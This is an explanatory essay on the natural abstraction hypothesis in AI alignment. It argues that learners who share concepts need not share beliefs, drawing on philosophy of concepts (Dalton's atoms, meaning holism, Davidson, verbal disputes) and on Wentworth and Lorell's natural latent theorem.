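# Convergent concepts and convergent beliefs in natural-abstraction arguments

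## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the inference from shared concepts to shared beliefs

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the conjecture that a wide variety of capable learners, human and artificial, will develop roughly the same concepts for sorting and summarising the same world. The standard statement comes from John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment (the effort to build AI systems that do what people want). In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (2021), Wentworth proposed that the physical world contains subsystems whose influence on anything far away can be summarised briefly, and that these subsystems are the objects and categories people already have words for.

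A concept, in this sense, is a way of sorting or summarising the world that can appear in many different beliefs. "This gas is at 300 kelvin" and "this gas is at 400 kelvin" both use the concept of temperature, but they contradict each other if they are about the same gas at the same moment. The natural abstraction hypothesis is about concepts. The claim that learners who converge on the same concepts will also come to hold the same, consistent beliefs is stronger, and the two are easy to confuse.

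### Gases, gears and babies

The molecules in a box of gas can be modelled as small hard balls that bounce off one another without losing energy. A complete description would list every ball's position and velocity, but it would be out of date almost at once. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Wentworth says that each collision between billiard balls roughly doubles the uncertainty about a ball's angle. Thirty collisions multiply it by about a billion (2^30), so an error far too small to measure soon makes the ball's position unpredictable. The collisions don't change the total energy, the number of molecules or the volume of the box, and from these a physicist can work out the temperature and pressure. A human, a machine or an alien trying to predict what the gas will do to a piston an hour from now would have little else to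 use.

Similarly, a gear contains an enormous number of jiggling atoms, but the next gear responds only to their average motion, so one number, the rotation angle, is enough to predict how the gearbox moves.

Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that for most physical systems, the information that matters far from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description of it. The second, human-compatibility, is that people use these summaries in everyday thought and language. The third, convergence, is that a wide variety of other learners arrive at approximately the same summaries. He treats the first two as empirical and hopes that theorems will settle much of the third.

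Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, who reviewed Wentworth's work, divided the hypothesis into narrower claims. The first is that most learners acquire subsets of one common stock of abstractions, so one learner may track how fast a gear turns and another how hot it is. The second is that this stock is roughly discrete. It includes speed and temperature but not arbitrary combinations of them, such as the square of the speed times the temperature, even though anyone could compute these. The third is that general-purpose learners can acquire any abstraction in the stock once their surroundings require it, as a person who has never seen snow learns the concept within minutes of encountering it. The fourth is that humans and machine-learning models both use abstractions from this stock.

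They put the mathematical claims in a separate group. Natural abstractions depend only on information that a system stores many times over, as when you can tell how fast a whole gear is turning from any small patch of it. Most information in our universe is not stored this way, because noise and chaos destroy it before it can spread. None of the claims in the whole breakdown is about what learners believe to be true.

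The same goes for one of the better everyday arguments for the hypothesis, which Wentworth gives in the interview. A baby can learn the word "apple" after seeing an apple and hearing the word once or twice. There are 2^1,000,000 possible images of a million bits each, and a rule for spotting apples must classify every one of them as apple or not. That allows 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules, and finding the right one by brute force would take something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. Since babies need only one or two, they must already have a very short list of things the word could mean, and natural abstractions would explain where that list comes from. But the baby has only learned to pick out apples, and still has to learn separately whether they grow on trees or underground.

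### Latent variables and predictive distributions

Formal work on the hypothesis replaces the words "concept" and "belief" with terms from probability theory. A latent variable is a quantity in a learner's model that explains what the learner observes but is never observed directly. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give the example of a die with an unknown bias. Only the rolls are observed, but once the learner knows the bias, earlier rolls provide no further information about later ones. A learner's predictive distribution assigns a probability to each possible observation, which here is a sequence of rolls.

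Here, latent variables serve as concepts, and beliefs are the probabilities that a learner assigns to the values of its latent variables and to what it will observe.

A coin shows how far the two can come apart. Suppose Ann and Ben both model a certain coin with the same latent variable, which has two possible values: the coin is fair, or it has heads on both sides. Ann thinks there is a 90% chance that it is fair, and Ben thinks there is a 10% chance. Ann's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. Ben's is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. They have exactly the same concept and would place very different bets. (A single tail would settle the matter for both of them, but then the tail has done the settling.)

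Two models can also make identical predictions about the world while using different concepts, and their internal workings may have nothing obvious in common. Wentworth and Lorell start from this problem, which they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Their theorem about what they call natural latents gives conditions that guarantee a translation from one model's latent variable to the other's.

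### The inference

With these terms in hand, the route from shared concepts to shared beliefs looks like this:

1. Better prediction requires better compression, that is, a description of the world shorter than the raw data.
2. The best compressions use the same variables.
3. Learners with the same variables accept the same propositions.
4. So capable learners share one consistent picture of the world.

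Premise 1 raises separate questions about what compression does to a single learner's beliefs. Premise 2 is close to the natural abstraction hypothesis itself, and the box of gas gives it some support. The gas does not support premise 3, the one at issue, which is the claim that learners with the same variables accept the same propositions. The physics explains why any good predictor would use a variable for temperature. But to estimate the temperature, a learner also needs a measurement or, failing that, some starting probabilities, and two learners can differ in both.

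Premise 3 can look stronger than it is for two reasons. First, some beliefs do seem to come with a concept. A person who denied that heating a sealed box of gas raises the pressure would hardly count as having the physicist's concept of temperature. But those are general beliefs about how temperature relates to other things, and they leave open how hot any particular gas is. Second, a good compression of a body of data has to record the values of its variables as well as the choice of variables, or nobody could recover the data from it. Two learners who compress *the same data* equally well may therefore agree about much more than their vocabulary. But the argument above does not include the premise that the learners have the same data, and that is a large assumption to add.

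The conclusion has a separate problem, which is that "consistent" has two meanings. People who call several witnesses consistent usually mean that the witnesses agree, but people who call one witness consistent mean that everything she said could be true together. For a learner that deals in probabilities, the second sense means that its probabilities obey the standard axioms, so that, for instance, the chances of rain and of no rain add up to 100%.

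Coherence and agreement do not imply each other. Ann and Ben are each perfectly coherent, yet they disagree about the coin. If both put the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and the chance of a dry day at 50%, they would agree completely but both be incoherent. So even a proof of premise 3 would establish only part of the conclusion, because learners who accept all the same propositions might be accepting the same contradictions.

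### What depends on the answer

Wentworth's reasons for caring about the hypothesis depend only on the claim about concepts. He states them most starkly in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, an essay on his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects advanced AI systems to think in terms alien to us. Wentworth argues that if natural abstraction fails badly enough, human words can't be translated faithfully into an AI's internal terms, so nobody can rely on the AI to follow an instruction as the speaker meant it. He gives Yudkowsky perhaps a 10–20% chance of being basically right about this. If natural abstraction holds, translation is possible, and Wentworth adds in the interview with Filan that researchers should then be able to find representations of familiar concepts inside neural networks.

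None of this requires an AI system to share our beliefs. Someone who wants it to leave the local wildlife alone needs it to have the concept of wildlife, but doesn't need it to share their beliefs about those animals.

If the stronger claim were true, and convergence on concepts also brought convergence on beliefs, contradictions should become rarer with scale. If two very capable models gave opposite answers to the same factual question, at least one of them would have variables that had not yet settled into their natural form, and more training should close the gap. The same would be true of a model that answered yes to a question and no to a paraphrase of it. Anyone who believed this could reasonably expect contradictions to disappear in larger models, and not spend much effort on them.

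If premise 3 is false, the hypothesis provides no such reassurance. Contradictions might still fade as models grow, but something else would have to cause it. Two models could share every concept and still disagree indefinitely. A researcher who found a variable for temperature inside a network would know which questions the network can represent, but would still have to find out how it answers them.

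### Who makes the stronger claim

The Platonic representation hypothesis, proposed by Huh and colleagues in 2024, holds that neural networks with different training are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A statistical model assigns probabilities, so on the face of it this is convergence in belief as well as in concepts. The measurements behind the proposal are more modest than this wording suggests. *Reality and Practice* (2026) accepts that the networks are converging but argues that the philosophical framing does not follow from the mathematics, which compares representations only by the kernels they induce. A kernel is roughly a table of how similarly a network represents each pair of inputs. Two networks might both represent photographs of whales and sharks as similar and still give different answers when asked whether a whale is a fish.

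Wentworth claims only that concepts converge. In the one-sentence version in his *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a wide range of learners converge "to approximately the same abstract concepts", with no mention of what they believe. When a reader of the 2021 post asked whether one could test convergence by checking that different learners make approximately the same predictions, Wentworth said no. He wrote that predictions might also turn out to agree, but that the hypothesis is about the structures learners use internally, and systems with very different internal structures can behave identically. On AXRP, he gave the extreme case of a system that encrypts all its inputs and decrypts its outputs, and so behaves optimally even though what happens in between looks like pure noise. Strictly speaking, these remarks are about the step from shared predictions to shared concepts, which is the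 reverse of premise 3, but they show that he treats convergence in predictions and convergence in concepts as separate questions.

Filan also asked Wentworth about whales, which some biblical texts class as fish and modern biologists don't. This seems to be a problem for the idea that everyone converges on the same categories. Wentworth replied that if people had no common concept behind a word, they would get confused whenever they tried to use it with each other. He said that whales sit at the edge of the fish cluster and also in the mammal cluster, and that the better classification depends on the purpose. "Fish" is more useful for body shape, and "mammal" is more useful for metabolism or the genome. He therefore counts the disagreement over whether whales are fish as no evidence against a shared concept of fish.

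In their formal work, Wentworth and Lorell assume that their two agents have the same predictive distribution over the observations in question, though the agents may disagree about other observations. They also assume that each agent's beliefs are internally consistent, because the agents are Bayesian and each one's beliefs form a single probability distribution.

Wentworth himself supplies the clearest case against premise 3 at the start of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*. He asks the reader to think of two people's models of the world as computer programs that are identical except for one parameter, which is set to 5 in one program and 0.3 in the other. When the programs run, that difference can change the values of many variables further down, so the two people can have very different beliefs about many things. Yet their concepts match about as closely as they could, since every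 variable in one program has an exact counterpart in the other.

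## How people can share a concept and disagree about it

Wentworth's two programs have the same variables but different values, and philosophers distinguish concepts from beliefs in a similar way. They usually start from propositions, which are claims that are either true or false. If Jill and Bob both believe that grass is green, there seems to be one proposition that they both believe.

A belief is the attitude of accepting a proposition as true or, where beliefs come in degrees, of assigning it a probability. A person can take other attitudes to the same proposition, such as hoping or doubting that grass is green. Concepts are components of propositions, so the proposition that grass is green contains the concepts of grass and of green. Margolis and Laurence (2007), in *The Ontology of Concepts*, describe two main views of what concepts are. On one, they are mental representations that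 make up a person's beliefs and desires, and on the other, they are abstract objects that exist outside anyone's mind. On both views, a concept on its own is neither true nor false, so people who share the concept of green can agree or disagree only about propositions that contain it, such as that grass is green.

Margolis and Laurence argue that people can share a concept even if concepts are in their heads. Two minds can contain separate instances of one type of representation, just as two people who each say "snow is white" produce two utterances of one sentence. The logician Gottlob Frege argued along these lines that concepts in the head could not be shared: each person's ideas belong to that person's mind alone. Margolis and Laurence reply that this confuses types with instances.

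The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) gives a common test, from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke, for whether two concepts are the same. Two concepts differ if swapping one for the other can turn a trivial thought into an informative one. For example, "George Orwell is George Orwell" is trivial, but "George Orwell is Eric Blair" is informative to many people, although both names belong to one man. So someone can think about the same thing through different concepts.

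A few concepts can be combined into many different thoughts. Margolis and Laurence estimate that if a speaker has ten words to choose from at each position, there are 10^20 different sentences of 20 words, nearly all of which nobody has ever uttered. People who share the vocabulary can consider the same sentences, but they still have to decide which ones to accept. If 20 yes-or-no questions are chosen so that no set of answers to some of them settles any of the others, there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, consistent ways to answer them. Two people with the same concepts could give opposite answers to all 20 and each be consistent.

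### Variables, general claims and particular cases

Learners can agree on the variables, on the general claims that relate them, and on particular cases. The box of gas from the previous section has all three levels of agreement.

Two students can both think about gases in terms of temperature, pressure and volume and still disagree about a general claim. One believes that if a sealed, rigid box of gas goes from 20°C to 40°C, the pressure inside doubles. The other knows that pressure is proportional to *absolute* temperature, which goes from about 293 to 313 kelvin, so the pressure rises by only about 7%. Even if the first student learns the correct law, the two could still disagree about whether a particular box is at 20°C or 25°C if one of them has a faulty thermometer.

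The students need shared variables to agree or disagree about either the law or the box. But students who agree on the law can still disagree about the box, as the faulty thermometer shows. They can also agree about the box without agreeing on the law, since a student with the wrong law can read a thermometer as well as anyone. Premise 3 of the argument in the previous section, that learners with the same variables accept the same propositions, requires shared variables to produce agreement on both.

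### Dalton's atoms

John Dalton, one of the founders of modern atomic theory, believed that atoms are indivisible. A chemist today believes that they are not. Verdejo, in *Understanding and disagreement in belief ascription*, starts from four things that seem true of this case:

1. Dalton and the modern chemist really do have these beliefs, so both have a concept of atom.
2. They are thinking about the same things in the world.
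3. They understand atoms differently. Dalton didn't just misapply the concept once or twice, since indivisibility was part of his whole way of thinking about atoms.
4. They disagree, and their beliefs contradict each other.

The fourth is the important one here. If one person says that bats have wings and another, thinking of cricket, says that bats don't, they haven't contradicted each other. If Dalton's word "atom" had expressed a different concept from ours, he and modern chemists wouldn't be contradicting each other either, and nobody could say that later chemists had proved him wrong about atoms.

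Two learners can therefore contradict each other only if they share the concepts involved, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that concept convergence will get rid of contradictions.

Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can even count some disagreements in its favour. People quarrel about why liberty matters and how much of it to trade for other things they value. If they had no common concept of liberty, it is hard to see how such a quarrel could get going, because they would have nothing to structure it around. (This is evidence about humans, who have a great deal else in common. Whether a very different kind of learner would have the concept is another question.)

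Verdejo uses the case to attack a principle he finds in many theories of belief, that people who understand a thing differently think different thoughts about it. Philosophers who accept this principle have to explain how Dalton and the chemist can still disagree. They can't just say that the two make opposite claims about the same particles, because opposite claims about the same object don't always amount to a disagreement. Hesperus, the evening star, and Phosphorus, the morning star, are both the planet Venus. An astronomer who hasn't discovered this may believe that Hesperus is Hesperus and that Hesperus is not Phosphorus. In terms of the objects alone, she both affirms and denies that Venus is Venus. Yet she isn't disagreeing with herself, and her reasoning may be faultless.

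Verdejo considers two other explanations. One requires each party to be able to identify what the other believes. A modern chemist can identify Dalton's beliefs by reading him, but Dalton could hardly have identified those of a chemist born long after his death, and disagreement has to be mutual. The other explanation treats our report of Dalton's belief as a loose translation of what he thought. The report can then be correct even if we don't know how he actually thought, so it no longer meets the first condition.

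Verdejo's own solution is to separate a concept from a person's understanding of it. Dalton and his modern counterpart share the public concept of atom but understand it differently, and this shows in what each is willing to call an atom. Verdejo thinks the distinction fits the work of Tyler Burge, who holds that a person can have a concept while partly misunderstanding it.

He calls the proposal a sketch, and he assumes the four conditions based on how people ordinarily talk about belief. A philosopher with a strong enough theory of concepts could reject one of them.

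### Meaning holism

Meaning holism is such a theory. Block's *Holism, Mental and Semantic* defines it as the doctrine that the content of a belief depends on its place in a whole web of beliefs. The alternatives are atomism, on which the content depends on none of the web, and molecularism, on which it depends on a small part. A molecularist might say that "chase" means "try to catch", so anyone who understands the word must link it to trying and catching but need not link it to anything else.

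Philosophers often trace holism to Quine's *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), where he attacked two assumptions. The first is that some truths are analytic, meaning that they hold because of what the words mean, whatever the facts are ("bachelors are unmarried"), while all other truths depend on facts. The second is that each meaningful statement can be translated on its own into claims about immediate experience. Against both, Quine argued that we test our beliefs against experience together. If the pressure gauge on a heated box gives a reading that conflicts with the gas law, a physicist can give up the law, but she can also blame the gauge or suspect a leak. Quine therefore called it nonsense to divide the truth of a single statement into a part that comes from language and a part that comes from fact.

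Conceptual-role theories lead from there to holism about concepts. They hold that a concept is defined by the part it plays in a person's reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014) sets out the usual argument. Some of the inferences people make with a word belong to its meaning. If some do, they all do, because separating them from the rest would require the line between meaning and fact that Quine rejected. A change in one word's meaning therefore changes all the others, through connections like those from "squirrel" to "animal", "animal" to "koala" and "koala" to "Australia". The encyclopedia now lists a version inspired by large language models, on which a word's meaning is its pattern of use among other words in a body of text.

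If holism of this kind is correct, it rescues premise 3. When a concept consists of the beliefs it figures in, learners who differ in belief also differ in concept. Learners with exactly the same concepts therefore have exactly the same beliefs, so concept convergence includes belief convergence. On this view, Dalton is no counterexample, because he didn't have our concept of atom. Even Wentworth's two programs would have different variables, since changing a parameter from 5 to 0.3 changes how the variables bear on one another.

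### The price of holism

Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued that if holism were true, nobody could change their mind. Someone who used to believe that dogs make good pets and now believes that they don't would have changed what she means by "dog" and "pet", so there would be no single proposition about which she had changed her mind. Two people with opposing views about dogs would likewise mean different things by "dog", so they wouldn't be disagreeing about the same proposition. Nor could anyone learn something new from a valid argument, because accepting the conclusion would change the meaning of the words partway through.

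Holists can accept all this, and some have. According to *Descriptive Atomism and Foundational Holism*, Fodor and Lepore knew this and relied mainly on a different objection, that the meaning of a phrase should follow from the meanings of its parts, but inferences don't combine in this way. From "it is a pet fish" you can infer that it probably weighs less than three ounces, but you can't infer this from "pet" or "fish" alone, or by combining what follows from each. Block replies that "weighs less than three ounces if it's a fish" is one of the inferences that belong to "pet", and that only someone who had already rejected holism would leave it out. This seems right as far as it goes, so the objection can't settle the matter by itself.

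The objection from disagreement is more serious here. No two people agree about everything, so on strict holism no two people have ever shared a concept. The natural abstraction hypothesis would then be false of humans, whatever tests on machines showed.

A holist can reply that two people who share most of their beliefs about cats have very similar concepts of cat, which is good enough for conversation. This reply fits the hypothesis rather well, since Wentworth claims only that learners converge on *approximately* the same concepts. But Fodor and Lepore ask how a holist can say that two people share most of their beliefs about cats. "Cats are mammals" is a shared belief only if both people mean the same by "mammal", which a strict holist denies. And for some words, people's beliefs aren't even similar. A person who has never been to Omaha may have almost no beliefs about it in common with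 someone who grew up there, though they can still talk about the city. Even where the reply works, it supports much less than the original argument needs, because approximately shared concepts would bring only approximately shared beliefs, with no guarantee about any particular belief.

A milder form of holism gives premise 3 no support. In *Moderate Holism and the Instability Thesis*, Jackman (1999) argues that meaning can depend on all of a person's beliefs without changing whenever one of them does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Meaning Holism* illustrate this with a mug. Suppose that a speaker's word "mug" refers to whatever set of objects would make most of her beliefs about mugs true. All of those beliefs help determine the set, but it stays the same if she stops believing that her favourite mug is in the kitchen and starts believing that it's in the study.

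The median of a list of numbers is similar. The median of 1, 4, 7, 9 and 30 is 7, and every number on the list helps determine it, but changing the 30 to 300 leaves it at 7. If concepts are like medians, two learners can differ in many beliefs and still have the same concept. Dalton is again a counterexample.

### Concepts fixed from outside

Externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. In the version that goes back to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, "cat" refers to cats because a chain of uses leads back to people who applied the word to cats. Dalton's "atom" would refer to atoms because atoms were the particles behind the chemical reactions he was trying to explain, even though he was wrong about their internal structure. Similarly, the chemists who discovered that water is H2O were learning about the same stuff people had already been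 calling water.

This allows extensive disagreement, because reference no longer depends on getting the facts right. But the causal story is incomplete. A word doesn't always keep its first referent. "Madagascar" once named part of the African mainland and now names an island. Naming also depends partly on belief. Someone who points at a cat and names it is also pointing at a mammal and an animal, and only her beliefs about what kind of thing she means to name can narrow down what the name refers to.

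The natural abstraction hypothesis might help explain how people who disagree can share a concept. If the world offers only a short list of good categories, as Wentworth argues in the case of babies learning the word "apple", then a speaker needs few beliefs to choose among them. The philosopher Brian Weatherson similarly holds that the meaning of "cat" depends partly on which of the candidate classes is most natural, so speakers might be wrong about what their own word applies to. Schwarz, in *Disagreement and Naturalness*, objects with an example in which a very natural class contains 95% of the things people call cats and 2% of the things they call mushrooms, and nobody could ever find this out. If "cat" meant that class, "there is a cat on the roof" would be true when the only thing on the roof was one of those mushrooms, even though anyone who trusted the speaker would expect a furry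 animal. So naturalness can help to choose among the meanings that fit how people use a word, but it's a poor guide when it conflicts with that use.

Some philosophers combine externalism with holism. On their view, a word has a wide meaning, which is its reference, and a narrow meaning, which is its role in one person's thinking. Dalton and the modern chemist can then disagree about the same thing because they share a wide meaning, even though their narrow meanings differ. Fodor and Lepore ask what connects the two meanings, and why a word couldn't have the narrow meaning of "water" but refer to the number four. Whatever the answer, the combination doesn't support premise 3, because people can share a wide meaning and differ in almost any belief, and they share narrow meanings as rarely as they agree completely.

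### How much agreement interpretation needs

Davidson (1974), in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme*, imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail by and says, "Look at that handsome yawl." Ketches and yawls both have two masts, but they differ in the position of the smaller mast at the back. The friend may have misjudged where that mast is and so have a false belief about the boat. But if his eyesight is good and he has a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch, and has made no mistake about the boat. What he says depends on both what he means and what he believes, and a listener can't separate the two from one sentence.

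An interpreter who starts out knowing neither what a speaker believes nor what the speaker's words mean can make progress only by assuming that the speaker is right about most things. If the speaker says a certain sentence only when it rains, the interpreter guesses that it means "it's raining", which already assumes that the speaker has true beliefs about the weather. Philosophers call this assumption the principle of charity. Davidson insists that it isn't optional, because until many of the speaker's sentences have been matched to the interpreter's own, there are no mistakes to find.

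This gives belief convergence its best support so far. If Davidson is right, nobody could have grounds for saying that two speakers share a language but hardly any beliefs. But he says that the method is meant to make meaningful disagreement possible, not to eliminate disagreement, which it couldn't do. Dalton and a modern chemist would agree about thousands of things, such as that gold is heavier than water and that chemists can weigh it, and this shared background makes their disagreement about atoms easy to identify. The argument therefore supports agreement on most matters but doesn't establish which ones, and much of that agreement may be on truisms. It also reverses the order of the original inference, since on Davidson's account an interpreter uses shared beliefs to identify shared concepts.

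Davidson also argued that when other people reject a sentence we accept, we can attribute this either to their beliefs or to their concepts, and neither the evidence nor any general rule determines which. He rejected the idea of a conceptual scheme that organises neutral experience. If it makes no sense to say that two peoples have different schemes, he added, it makes no sense to say that everyone has the same one. Taken at face value, this counts against the natural abstraction hypothesis as much as against its denial.

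Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that researchers sometimes have evidence that Davidson's interpreter lacks. The interpreter has only the sentences that a speaker accepts as true, whereas the hypothesis is about variables inside learners, which researchers can sometimes examine directly. They would still have to work out what a given variable represents, though, and Davidson's problem may recur there.

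### A test for verbal disputes

People can often tell disagreements about words from disagreements about facts, even if no principle separates the two in every case. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, takes an example from William James. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree is always between them. The dispute is over whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if going round means being north, east, south and west of it in turn, but not if it means being in front of it, then beside it, then behind it. Once the two sides see this, they have nothing left to argue about.

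Chalmers defines a dispute over a sentence as verbal when it arises *wholly* because the parties disagree about the meaning of an expression in the sentence. To test for this, he suggests banning the expression. The parties then use the remaining words to look for a sentence that they still disagree about and that bears on the original question. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal.

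Three cases from earlier come out as one would hope:

- **Dalton and the modern chemist.** Without the words "atom" and "indivisible", they can ask whether anything could break up the smallest particles of oxygen that take part in chemical reactions. Dalton says no and the chemist says yes, so they disagree about the facts.
- **Ann and Ben.** They may not call the coin "fair" or "two-headed", but they can ask whether a hundred tosses will include at least one tail. Ann puts the chance at almost exactly 90% and Ben at almost exactly 10%. They disagree about the facts too.
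- **Whales.** Chalmers quotes Ishmael, the narrator of *Moby Dick*, who calls the whale a fish in defiance of the biologist Linnaeus. Ishmael knows that whales have lungs and warm blood. Without the word "fish", the two may have nothing left to disagree about.

Whether a dispute over a sentence is verbal or factual depends on what else the parties agree on. For example, if two people agree that the man went round some animal, but one says it was a squirrel and the other says a mouse, their dispute over "the man went round the squirrel" is factual.

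Chalmers complicates Verdejo's argument. Suppose both parties to the squirrel dispute intend "go round" to mean whatever it means in English, and it has only one English meaning. Then one asserts the same proposition that the other denies, so by Verdejo's standard they share a concept and contradict each other. Yet their dispute is still a pointless one about words, because one of them has the English meaning wrong. So people must share a concept to contradict each other, but those who do may not disagree about the man and the squirrel.

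The test can fail when the disputed word is so basic that no other words can replace it. It also works only if the parties mean the same by the remaining words, which a strict holist won't grant. Weatherson thinks that some disputes are neither verbal nor factual. Two people might agree on every neutral fact about an action and mean the same by "good", and still disagree about whether the action was good. Schwarz replies that at least one of them must then be reasoning imperfectly. If Weatherson is right, some disagreements would remain even between learners who share their concepts and all the neutral facts.

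### Thin and thick concepts

The inference from shared concepts to shared beliefs has a problem on either of two views of what a concept is. On the thin view, a concept is a way of sorting things, and a person can have it while being badly wrong about those things. Most of Wentworth's evidence, such as the baby who learns to pick out apples, is about concepts of this kind. On this view, premise 2, that capable learners end up with the same variables, has some support, but premise 3 is false. Dalton is one of many counterexamples to premise 3.

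On a thick view, having a concept includes having the beliefs that go with it. Premise 3 is then true by definition, but premise 2 becomes much harder to establish. To show that all good predictors share the thick concept of temperature, we would first have to show that they hold the same beliefs about every box of gas, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. An argument that uses thin concepts in premise 2 and thick ones in premise 3 looks valid only because it uses the word "concept" for both.

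A molecularist might try to avoid the dilemma by building only a few core beliefs into each concept. Concept convergence would then bring agreement only on that core. It would also be hard to know which beliefs belong in the core. Before anyone had split an atom, indivisibility must have looked like a safe choice, since the word "atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable". Physicists later found that atoms have parts but kept calling them atoms.

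## What the natural latent theorem assumes and what it delivers

The mathematical work on natural abstraction uses thin concepts, since a learner can have a latent variable while being wrong about its value. Wentworth and Lorell prove a theorem about when the value of one learner's latent variable determines the value of another's. The theorem is a useful test of premise 3, the claim that learners with the same variables accept the same propositions, because the proof shows which shared beliefs it assumes and which it derives.

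### Alice's model and Bob's model

Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models include two observable quantities, X₁ and X₂, and each model also has a latent variable, A for Alice and B for Bob. The two latent variables may have nothing obvious in common. In one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, the environment is a box of gas that has reached an even temperature. X₁ could be the detailed state of a chunk of gas at the left end of the box, and X₂ the state of a chunk at the right end.

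Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob have the same predictive distribution over these two quantities. For all values x₁ and x₂,

P_Alice(x₁, x₂) = P_Bob(x₁, x₂).

They call this agreement on observables. They also assume mediation, which means that each learner's latent variable accounts for everything the two observables have to do with each other. For every value a of Alice's variable,

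P_Alice(x₁, x₂ | a) = P_Alice(x₁ | a) × P_Alice(x₂ | a),

and the same goes for Bob. If you don't know the temperature of the gas, a hot left end gives you good reason to expect a hot right end. If you do know it, the exact motions of the molecules on the left tell you nothing more about those on the right.

(Alice and Bob also have to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂ in the same way, so they start with a little agreement about concepts too.)

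The remaining condition is redundancy. A variable is redundant if X₁ alone is enough to determine it and X₂ alone is too. In symbols, there are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of its picture, because you can tell the colour from any one of them.

A natural latent satisfies both mediation and redundancy. Mediation ensures that the variable contains enough information, and redundancy stops it from containing too much. The full state of the left-hand chunk of gas is a mediator, because someone who knows it has nothing left to learn from the left-hand chunk. But it isn't redundant, because nobody could work it out from the right-hand chunk. A variable that always equals 7 is redundant but isn't a mediator, because it doesn't explain why the two chunks are equally hot. Temperature satisfies both conditions, at least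 approximately.

### A mediator determines any redundant variable

Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that if B is a mediator and A is redundant, then B determines A. When both conditions hold exactly, fixing B makes X₁ and X₂ independent, so anything you compute from X₁ is independent of anything you compute from X₂. Since you can compute A from either one alone, A must be independent of itself once B is fixed. That is possible only if A can't vary, so B determines A.

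Wentworth and Lorell describe this as a flow of information. Whatever X₁ and X₂ share must pass through B, and A is something they share.

The proof also depends on Alice and Bob agreeing on observables. Redundancy means that Alice is certain f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) will be equal, while mediation by B holds under Bob's probabilities. The proof can combine the two conditions only because Bob has the same predictive distribution as Alice, and so is also certain of the equality. If he thought the two ends of the box might have different temperatures, the argument would fail.

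*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms*, which derives similar results, notes that some people may find it suspect to put latent variables into one joint distribution with everything else. The worry is mild when redundancy is exact, because A can then be computed from X₁, and Bob can add that calculation to his own model without taking anything else from Alice's.

### Two batches of coin flips

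Real cases usually meet the conditions only approximately, so Wentworth and Lorell measure each condition's error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. The redundancy error is the average uncertainty about the latent variable that remains after someone has seen only one of the observables.

In the worked example, Carol flips a coin 1,000 times and notes the median, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. With heads as 1 and tails as 0, the median is whichever side came up more often. She doesn't know the coin's bias and considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely.

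The bias is an exact mediator, since the batches are independent once Carol knows it. The median of the first batch is only approximately redundant, because someone who saw only the second batch would occasionally get it wrong. Wentworth and Lorell calculate the error as 0.058 bits.

They check this figure with a rough estimate. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, so the median is seriously in doubt only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. Carol gives that a probability of about 0.06. In that range the median is close to a toss-up, which is about 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 × 1 = 0.06 bits.

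According to the theorem, the bias then determines the median with an error of at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. The bound is loose because it counts the redundancy error once for each batch, even though the first batch has none. Wentworth and Lorell leave the proof that 0.058 bits is enough as an exercise.

The translation goes only one way. If you know the coin lands heads 90% of the time, you can be almost certain of the median. But if you know only that heads came up more often, the bias might be 55% or 95%. So someone who knows the median can still learn a lot about the second batch from the first, which is why the median isn't a natural latent.

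### When translation is guaranteed

Suppose Alice's and Bob's models agree on observables and both satisfy mediation. By the second theorem, Alice can then be sure that she can recover her variable from Bob's, without knowing which variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part follows at once from the first theorem. Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's is a mediator, so Bob's determines hers.

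For the "only if" part, Wentworth and Lorell suppose that Bob uses X₁ itself as his latent variable, so that his "concept" of the gas is a complete record of the molecules in the left-hand chunk. This is an odd choice, but it is allowed because X₁ trivially mediates between X₁ and X₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this case, so X₁ must be enough to determine her variable. Bob could also have chosen X₂, so X₂ must be enough too. Her variable is therefore redundant by definition, and since it was already a mediator, it is a natural latent.

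If Bob's variable is also natural, translation works in both directions. Wentworth and Lorell point out that this makes translation possible only in principle, and that Bob and the other agent would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

### Shared predictions as a premise

The theorem assumes agreement on observables, which is already a lot of shared belief. In the gas example, Alice and Bob must assign the same probability to every possible state of the two chunks. Given that agreement, the theorem gives conditions under which their concepts are translatable. Premise 3 instead infers shared beliefs from shared concepts, and no step of the proof supports that inference. Citing the theorem as a reason to expect learners with the same concepts to agree mistakes one of its assumptions for its conclusion.

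The theorem does lead to some agreement about the latent variables themselves. If A and B are both exact natural latents over the same observables, each determines the other, so their values match one to one. If Alice's variable is the temperature in Celsius and Bob's is in Fahrenheit, for example, his is 68 whenever hers is 20. This holds for every observation they consider possible. Alice could examine only the left end of the box and Bob only the right end, and they would still find the same temperature. They also agree beforehand on how likely each temperature is, because the probability that A is 20 is the total probability of the observations that would make it 20, and Bob gives those observations the same total.

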